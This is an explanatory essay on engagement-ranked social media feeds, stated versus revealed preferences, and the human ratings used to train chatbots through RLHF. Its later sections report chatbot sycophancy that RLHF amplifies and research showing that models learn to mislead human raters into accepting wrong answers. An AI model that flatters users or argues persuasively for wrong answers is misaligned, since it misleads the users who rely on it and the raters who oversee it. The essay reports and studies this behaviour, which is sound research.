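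Longer tests would fix only some of this. Clickbait disappoints people and eventually drives them away, so a company that runs long tests has a commercial reason to demote it. But Cunningham reports that nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship often raise retention as well as engagement, and that users asked about such posts have often been more positive than platforms expected. Even if a company ran every test for two years, its retention figures would give it no commercial reason to show less of this material.

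### How far item surveys have spread

In an item survey, a platform asks a small sample of users a question about one item. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop reported that they already used models to predict the answers. These models are not very accurate. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers.

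A model that weak can still be useful because a feed has so many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the post that the model ranks highest out of 1,000 will get an answer about 0.65 SD above the average. A perfect predictor's top pick would be about five times as far above the average.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. Participants found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Nearly everyone answers 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube has used mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

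Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since published some. Its Reels survey model, described in January 2026, takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs and learns which go with real interest. Meta measured its precision, the share of videos identified as matching a user's interests that really did, at 63.2%, up from the 48.3% mentioned earlier. (The "more than 70%" in press reports seems to refer to overall accuracy, which rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.) In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, and retention also improved.

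In this case, asking people what interested them was also good for business. But a company can also choose its questions by how well they predict retention. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another Meta survey, which asks whether people intend to come back for similar content. The paper recommends this survey because it predicts next-day retention better than questions about immediate satisfaction do. Choosing an item survey this way gives a better forecast of use, whether or not that use is good for people.

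*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on only about 0.5% of views, because the question interrupts people. Under 2% of those asked respond, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training the behavioural records outweigh these answers, so the engineers dedicated a small set of parameters to them. Satisfaction rose in A/B tests, and the company now uses the method in its live system.

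The scarcity of survey answers is therefore a real obstacle, but engineers can partly overcome it. Companies' disclosures about their formulas suggest that surveys still count for less than engagement. Meta uses more than 100 models to rank posts from a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages, and it lists the main predictions they make. The group of predictions it uses most is largely about engagement, such as clicking, sharing and watching, though it also includes whether the user would want to see more from the author. The prediction of whether a post is "worth your time" is in the next group. A predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's rank.

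X relies on engagement more openly. In 2023, when it was still Twitter, it became the first large platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the piece, was pleased that the formula ignored passive behaviour such as pausing over a tweet, because people pause over trashy posts they would never share. X released new code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports, and its current formula does count time spent on a post.

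### Why well-being hardly moves in tests

Platforms have also looked for effects on users' lives in general and mostly found none. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new MSI ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced negative social comparison by 2% but left well-being unchanged.

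Users' satisfaction with the product itself was almost as hard to change. Facebook staff concluded in 2020 that measures of user sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

The 2018 survey gives some support to the view that there was never much welfare at stake. If Facebook split its 100,000 respondents evenly, the survey would probably have detected an effect as small as about 0.02 SD, so MSI probably did not make the average user much more miserable within six months. This is evidence against blaming MSI for widespread unhappiness.

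But an effect of 0.02 SD is not trivial. If one SD is about two points of life satisfaction, as assumed earlier, then at the UK Treasury's price an effect of that size lasting a year would be worth roughly £500 per user. In the experiments on leaving Facebook, quitting entirely for several weeks improved well-being by 0.06 to 0.09 SD, so we shouldn't expect reordering the posts to have an effect much larger than 0.02 SD.

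Facebook's survey compared two rankings that were both based largely on engagement. Neither group had a feed designed to improve users' lives, so the null result is little evidence about how such a feed would affect them.

Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that platforms have no effect. Experiments that compare individual users miss the ways publishers adapt to a ranking formula. If a Polish party posts more attacks because attacks reach more people, users in the holdout group see them too, so comparing the groups does not reveal the change. An average change of 1% can also hide a 10% change for a tenth of users, and diet videos that are harmless to most people may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Participants disagreed about how common such differences are. Several platforms reported seeing them frequently, while others thought most ranking changes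 affected all groups about equally.

Narrower questions have produced clearer results. One platform told the workshop that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but quite difficult to improve their general well-being. Another suggested testing larger changes to ranking and asking users about a whole session, which is broader than asking about one post and less noisy than asking about their lives. Some platforms already ask this at the start of a user's next visit. A viewer who stayed up until 2 a.m. could then report that she regretted it, but the survey would miss users who didn't come back.

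## Does ranking by engagement show people what they say they value?

Companies' experiments mostly measured whether people came back. Outside researchers have instead asked users about the posts in their feeds and used browser extensions to change those feeds. They found that engagement ranking matches what people say they want slightly better than a chronological feed does, except on politics, where it does worse.

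### Two selves, one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted a refill. Like the well-meaning host, the company in their model wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

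Each user in the model has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. She gets an average value v from each item until she has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The impulsive self just reacts to the item on the screen. With probability p an item hooks it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average, a session has

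Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers the extra ones she watched because she couldn't stop. If the expected value is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
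|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a company made its feed steadily more moreish, the user's sessions would nearly triple in length, and then she would quit "cold turkey". Engagement peaks at 15 items, exactly where the app is worth nothing to her, and a 14-item session is worth only 1. But sessions can also get longer for a good reason. If the company instead found videos that held her real interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93 with p at zero, she would also watch 14 items, but they would be worth 28 to her.

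Some moreishness can be good for the user. If the videos that are harder to stop watching are also better, so that v = 3 + p, the user does best when p is about 0.55. She then watches about six items and gets a value of 11.5, more than she would get from a feed with no pull. A company maximizing engagement would raise p to about 0.94, where she watches nearly 20 items and gets no value from them. Engagement can also mislead when the user has no impulsive self, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

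Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has. A company could ask a sample of users how they felt about a session and check whether longer sessions were better or worse. This takes far fewer answers than training a ranking model on surveys. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. Minimising regret would be a poor goal, though, because people who never open the app have no sessions to regret.

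The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, though Bernheim and Rangel said that patterns of choice alone can't justify doing so. It also assumes that the user knows how long she is likely to get stuck and stays away if the visit isn't worth it. An app can therefore waste nearly all its potential value, but it can't leave her worse off on average than having no app. The experiments in which people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook suggest that real users are less far-sighted than the model's user, or that they stay for other reasons, such as not wanting to miss what their friends are discussing.

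### What Twitter's ranking showed people

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023 to find out whether a real feed departs from what users say they want. They recruited 806 American users to install a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets from each person's personalised timeline, covering the page so that nobody could read them early. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. This chronological timeline reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so any difference between the two timelines comes from the ranking.

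Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was and how it made them feel about each party.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
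| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling toward the other party | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling toward their own party | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had predicted that the engagement timeline would leave readers happier and less angry, since companies test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to things that cheer them up. Readers felt happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results for partisanship, hostility and the tweet writers' emotions were much the same when GPT-4 rated the tweets in place of the readers.

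The engagement timeline did slightly better overall than the chronological one on stated preference. The chronological timeline doesn't select for good tweets, so a system that can choose among a large number of them should beat it easily.

For political tweets, the engagement ranking was worse than no ranking at showing people what they said they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement timeline, so the ranking fit their revealed preferences while showing them political tweets they said they didn't want. This is fairly good evidence that stated and revealed preferences conflict, though it comes from one site over about two weeks. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and each had to answer questions about some twenty tweets in a row.

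### Some choices match people's values better than others

A newer study of the same site, now called X, helps explain the mismatch (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The researchers asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal achievement. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The researchers compared how each person ranked the values with how the values ranked in various sets of posts, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

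| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the user follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the ranking favours | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, and they like and repost accordingly, but they often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which a Democrat replies to a post she objects to, the system learns to show her more posts like it, and she replies again. They haven't tested this causally, and their engagement data is limited to 961 labelled actions by 149 people. When they repeated the study, the ranking again correlated negatively with Democrats'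 values, but the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

Following, liking and replying are all choices, and X can easily log each of them. X might therefore bring its feed closer to its users' values without running a survey, by giving less weight to replies. The problem in this case seems to be which choices the company weights most, and ease of recording can't explain that.

### Ranking by what people say they want

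Milli and colleagues also tested ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had rated as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then made a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and readers had reported feeling better after reading its tweets.

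But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new timeline also didn't differ significantly from the engagement one in how it made readers feel about either party. So a platform that gave people the political posts they asked for might show them fewer views they disagree with and about as many insults aimed at their opponents.

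Engagement ranking can also favour a user's own group. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found that for 51 far-left users, Twitter's ranking made tweets from far-left accounts they followed about 22% more visible, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. An earlier study of Facebook that Milli and colleagues discuss found that engagement ranking favoured people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. In politics, however, people still seem to prefer their own side after reflection.

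The new timeline drew on a very small pool of tweets, half of them already chosen for engagement. If civil tweets from the other party were rare in that pool, readers had little chance to ask for them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. This only worked because someone had decided that hostility was bad, a judgement that didn't come from the readers' answers.

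A small study of young adults had more hopeful results. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Each person then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind belonged in an ideal feed. Participants put far more coins on posts from reliable sources than on posts from unreliable ones, but they had reacted to both about equally often. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more.

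In interviews, the participants built a news feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They favoured trustworthy sources and, unlike the timeline in the Twitter audit, contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking.

Kim and colleagues' study can't show how common the gap is, because they interviewed only people who had one, and their final sample was 20. Of the 38 people who qualified for the study, 34 showed a gap, but the test was easy to meet. It counted anyone who reacted to a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or less, when an even split would have given each post just over one. The interviews also asked what an imaginary person should see, and people may recommend a more balanced mix of posts to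 others than they want for themselves. The Twitter audit instead asked users about their own feeds.

How researchers ask people what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* reports that people preferred feeds built from interviews about what they wanted 48% of the time, but still preferred the baseline feed, which didn't use their answers, 29% of the time. Feeds built from a more structured manual process did no better than the baseline.

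None of these studies followed people for long enough to see whether their lives went better with the feed they asked for. Someone may want angry tweets about the other party because she enjoys them or thinks she has a duty to stay informed, and still be worse off for reading them.

### Feeds designed to be better for society

The largest test of alternative rankings, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), aimed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans rather than to get more clicks or give users what they asked for. Stray, Baker and colleagues chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. In the study, 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. For about six months around the 2024 presidential election, the extension either left a person's feeds unchanged or applied one of the five rankings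 on all three sites.

The first two rankings in the table moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the second also moved down posts with insults and outrage. The third added posts that break political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted average supporters of both parties would find valuable. The last added news from 95 reliable outlets, which made up at most 15% of the feed. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

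| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience on the sites (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Posts that break stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Posts valued by both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
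| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

Polarisation here means the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one. On a 100-point scale, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points. In recent decades it has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and with that many tests one result this significant could easily arise by chance. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X by other researchers found a similar drop of about 2 points.

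The effects on time were small in minutes but not in proportion, since participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X through their desktop browsers. They also spent about 0.2 minutes less a day on Reddit, out of nearly two. Outsiders pursuing a different goal shouldn't have been able to increase time spent on X if its own ranking had been the best possible at holding attention. However, the rise on X may be smaller than the headline figure. The separate estimates for the five rankings average only about 0.13 minutes, and the published figures for all five together are almost identical to those for the first two alone.

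People's experience of the sites got slightly worse. The researchers measured this by asking users whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from two rankings, the one that added news and the one that broke stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that bad news can upset people, posts that contradict someone's views can be unpleasant to read, and strangers' posts may have displaced posts from accounts the user followed.

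Adding reliable news to feeds in this experiment reduced polarisation but made the sites a little less pleasant to use, and it didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of current events. The young adults in Kim and colleagues' study said an ideal feed should contain reliable news, but the participants here hadn't asked for it, so this isn't a direct test of giving people what they say they want. It does show that a feed can be better for society and feel worse to the person reading it, so someone who judged the ranking only by its users' experience would have rejected it.

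The experiment found no clear change in well-being. The average difference on the WHO-5 scale was −0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of 0.02 SD, which is not trivial if it lasts a year. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, and the extension couldn't change what anyone saw on a phone, so people who scrolled mostly on their phones would hardly have noticed a difference.

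## What do the human ratings used to train chatbots record?

The standard way to train a chatbot relies on paid raters' judgments of its answers, whereas platforms rank feeds mainly by what users do. Researchers call these ratings "preferences", but they also use the word for a user's pick between two answers and sometimes for behaviour such as returning the next day. Of the three, only returning comes close to what economists call revealed preference.

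### What it costs to choose

The woman who bought six films and two books paid £18, gave up the other bundle, and kept what she chose. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question doesn't use either answer herself, and she is paid the same whichever one she picks.

| Data | Who decides | What she gives up | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rating | A contractor following written rules | Nothing | Her judgement of the answers' quality |
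| User's pick between two answers | The person who asked | A few seconds | A stated preference between the answers |
| Returning the next day | The user | Time she could have spent elsewhere | A revealed preference for coming back |

Users who vote on a site such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's picks, are judging answers to their own questions. But they have already read both answers when they vote, so they lose nothing by picking either. Someone who returns the next day gives up time she could have spent on something else, but the record doesn't show what she would have done instead, or which of the previous day's answers led her to return.

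Some datasets don't fit neatly into the table. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment counts as preferred over an earlier one if it has a higher score. Voting is behaviour, but it takes only a tap, and most people who upvote legal advice presumably don't have the legal problem it addresses.

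### What raters are told to reward

The best-known early instructions for raters come from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The paper describes the resulting model as aligned with the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly these contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

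The instructions did address welfare. They defined a harmless answer as one that wouldn't cause physical, psychological or social harm, and they ruled out bad real-world advice. In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from an assistant who was trying to help them. But these rules were for the final evaluation, where truth and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. When raters produced the training data, they put helpfulness first. A rater following the instructions could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages.

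Raters also couldn't see how people would use an answer. At first they marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped this label because it required too much speculation, and relied instead on narrower labels, such as whether an answer contained violence or denigrated a protected group. This is a fairly clear case of measurability bias, though it affected how the researchers tested the model more than how they trained it.

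The instructions given to raters seem to have influenced how the model answers. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied at length that it depended on many unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

More recent rulebooks are longer. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page document from January 2025. Under these guidelines, raters score answers on six criteria before comparing them, and the software does not allow the top satisfaction score for any answer that is even slightly harmful or not fully truthful. Apple's list of harms includes emotional manipulation and "illusory reliance", which directly concern users' welfare, but also content about Apple's own brand. After scoring the answers,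 raters still ask themselves which one they would rather receive.

Apple had issued two earlier versions in the previous four months or so, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked*. According to 9to5Mac, Politico later reported that new rules in March 2025 changed the guidance on diversity programmes, elections and vaccines. AppleInsider reports that Apple and its subcontractor deny that the policy changed. Either way, when a company revises its rating rules, the recorded "preferences" can change even if the raters' own opinions don't.

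Some datasets give raters much more freedom than others. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 raters spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of research reports and gave them no fixed weights, so that the data would capture their own trade-offs. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people with legal training wrote marking criteria, a program or a language model scored the answers, and a person checked the result. The dataset keeps only the pairs on which the person agreed with the automatic scoring. Both papers describe their data as preferences, although the legal data are closer to exam marks.

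### From picks to a score

Developers usually turn comparisons into a reward model with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2.2 wins about 90%.

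The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from a model of choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce, who assumed that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight, v, and that a person picks A over B with probability v_A/(v_A + v_B). Writing each weight as exp(r) gives the formula. AI researchers often read it as a description of someone who tends to pick what she values most but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

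Developers fit the formula by choosing the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. If many people compare the same two answers, A and B, the fitted gap between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of picks for A to picks for B.

Suppose ten raters compare two answers to a question about losing weight, each judging what would be better for herself. Answer A recommends a strict fasting plan, and answer B a moderate one. Nine raters would gain 1 unit of welfare from A relative to B. The tenth, who has had an eating disorder, would lose 20. Nine pick A and one picks B, so:

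r_A − r_B = ln(9/1) ≈ 2.2

Change in total welfare from choosing A = 9 × 1 − 20 = −11

Training pushes the chatbot toward A, although B would be better for the group. The fitted gap would be the same whether the tenth rater stood to lose 2 units or 2,000, because her pick counts once either way. The formula treats nine picks out of ten as a strong preference, but here they reflect a weak preference that many people share.

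Ratings record some information about the strength of preferences if raters choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. If each rater's own choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the nine each pick A only 73% of the time, while the tenth almost always picks B. A then wins about 66% of comparisons, and its lead in the reward model's scores shrinks to about 0.65. If the nine gained only 0.1 each, they would choose almost at random, A would win about 47% of the time, and the reward model would correctly favour B.

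Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how badly such pooling can go wrong. In their model, every user has her own values and makes noisy choices, but RLHF fits one set of scores, as if all the picks came from a single "mythical user". They define distortion as the best average utility a method could have achieved divided by the average utility it does achieve, in the worst case. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

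(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably she picks the answer she values more. At β = 5, she picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The bound at this β is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method achieves only about 40% of the highest achievable average utility.

RLHF can do much worse, with worst-case distortion that can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the chatbot close to its starting point, as it normally does. An alternative method, which looks for answers that no rival answer would beat in a vote, comes close to the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee. These are theorems about worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare users of real chatbots lose.

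A similar problem arises even if nobody disagrees. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no method can always find the model a developer would most prefer if it uses only which answer won each comparison. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another has better spelling. A developer who cares mostly about medicine and one who cares mostly about spelling would both pick the better advice in one comparison and the better spelling in the other. Any method using only those picks would have to treat the two developers alike, so it would disappoint one of them.

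Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements, and raters reported that each took only about 6% to 10% longer than simply picking the better answer. In a test with pairs of models that differed on three prompts, training on the stated amounts favoured people's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on picks. In full training, using the amounts improved the chatbot mainly on the comparisons raters valued most, and it did worse on style.

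In the weight-loss example, payments that matched each rater's gain or loss would average −1.1 for A, so the reward model would favour B. But the payments in the study were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum put raters on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This assumes that people's stakes vary equally, the sort of comparison Robbins said nobody could verify. If strength of preference takes little extra time to record, though, difficulty alone doesn't explain why developers so often leave it out. Whitfill and Slocum say that earlier researchers feared such answers would be noisy and tiring to give, so developers may have left it out because they overestimated these problems.

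### How stable the ratings are

Raters can also give scores without having any settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which people scored material on a scale up to 100. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to a reworded version.

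The same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on 20% of closely matched pairs in the first dataset and 36% in the second, which measured harm. More consistent raters also rated material as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographics and ideology predicted little about who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily screen them out in advance.

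The inconsistency and the flipped verdicts are measured results, but their meaning is less clear. The matched pairs in the harm dataset came from only seven pairs of prompts. Someone who calls nearly everything very harmful will also give consistent ratings, so the consistent raters may be stricter without being better judges. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

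Their explanation is that many ratings are "non-attitudes", answers people give to be cooperative when they have no real opinion. They classified 25 of 44 cases this way, but they had chosen those cases because the scores for identical material conflicted, so the result doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. They accept that raters often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

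Direct comparisons can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Different raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, but people may agree with their own earlier choices about as often as they agree with one another.

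Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long, distressing work may change what raters reward, perhaps making them favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. This is still a hypothesis. Suppose rested raters prefer a frank answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, and exhausted raters prefer it 30% of the time. Once exhausted raters supply more than a third of the comparisons, the soothing answer will be preferred overall, and collecting more data under the same conditions won't change that. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem either if colleagues on the same shift are tired in the same way.

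Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and an audit to test them, but they haven't shown that the effect exists. Companies rarely publish data on raters' breaks, workload or earlier tasks, and most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen harmful content rather than those who compare answers. Futurism describes data labellers as typically overworked and underpaid, but the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found it repetitive.

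### Agreement and persuasion

There is better evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user, which makes chatbots sycophantic. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human comparisons in 2023 and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A chatbot may therefore reassure the late-night viewer who asks whether one more video can hurt.

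A small bias in the ratings can become a large one in the chatbot. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has weight λ, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a user is mistaken, the starting model agrees with her half the time, and raters pick the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

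| Penalty weight (λ) | How often the trained chatbot agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

In a formal analysis of this amplification, Shapira and colleagues (2026) found that its direction depends on how endorsing the user's view covaries with score among the answers the starting model would give. Training increases agreement if the answers that endorse the user's view tend to score higher. Covariance played the same role in ranking videos, where selecting for the metric could also select for its errors.

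Raters can also mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long passages and their solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Raters with more time or better tools might have caught more errors, but each rating would have cost more.

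Newer chatbots still show sycophancy, especially where answers are hard to check. An automatic classifier used by Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These figures don't show that ratings caused the sycophancy, and developers also use other signals in training. OpenAI listed changes to how it used ordinary users' feedback among the possible causes of a sycophantic ChatGPT update in April 2025 (also quoted in Willison, 2026).

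### Preference as a target and as evidence

Better ratings wouldn't satisfy critics who think preference is the wrong thing to aim for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and two people may rank options the same way for different reasons. A system that learns only the ranking may not be able to extend it to a new case.

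Some values may also not be comparable on a single scale. In the paper's example, someone can either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She might not think that either option is better, or that they are equally good. A reward model gives each option a number, so it must score one higher or both the same. Preferences also change over time, sometimes because people have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, as Sen worried. A record of preferences doesn't show which ones an AI system should serve.

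Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learned rewards can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade off competing considerations. They also argue that developers misdescribe RLHF, because a rater usually judges whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it is truthful or follows the instructions, rather than what she wants or what would be best for the user overall. On this view, developers are already teaching chatbots the standards of a role, and for a general-purpose chatbot the right role is a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to her, and sometimes put her deeper values ahead of her immediate request.

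If this view is right, standard chatbot training doesn't aim at revealed preference, so its failures need a different explanation from those of a feed that maximises clicks. But whoever writes the standards then has a lot of power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, whereas Apple wrote its own.

They also question whether all raters' judgements should count equally. For harmful content, they suggest giving priority to the people most at risk, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This last rule would select the moderate plan in the weight-loss example, and would do so even if the tenth rater stood to lose only 2 units and the strict plan would raise total welfare by 7.

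Preference data can be good evidence of quality even though they don't define it, and this is their best defence. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On one test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It improved in these ways even though raters had put helpfulness above truth when producing the training data. Raters who had supplied none of the training data liked its answers about as much as raters who had, so it hadn't merely learned its trainers' tastes.

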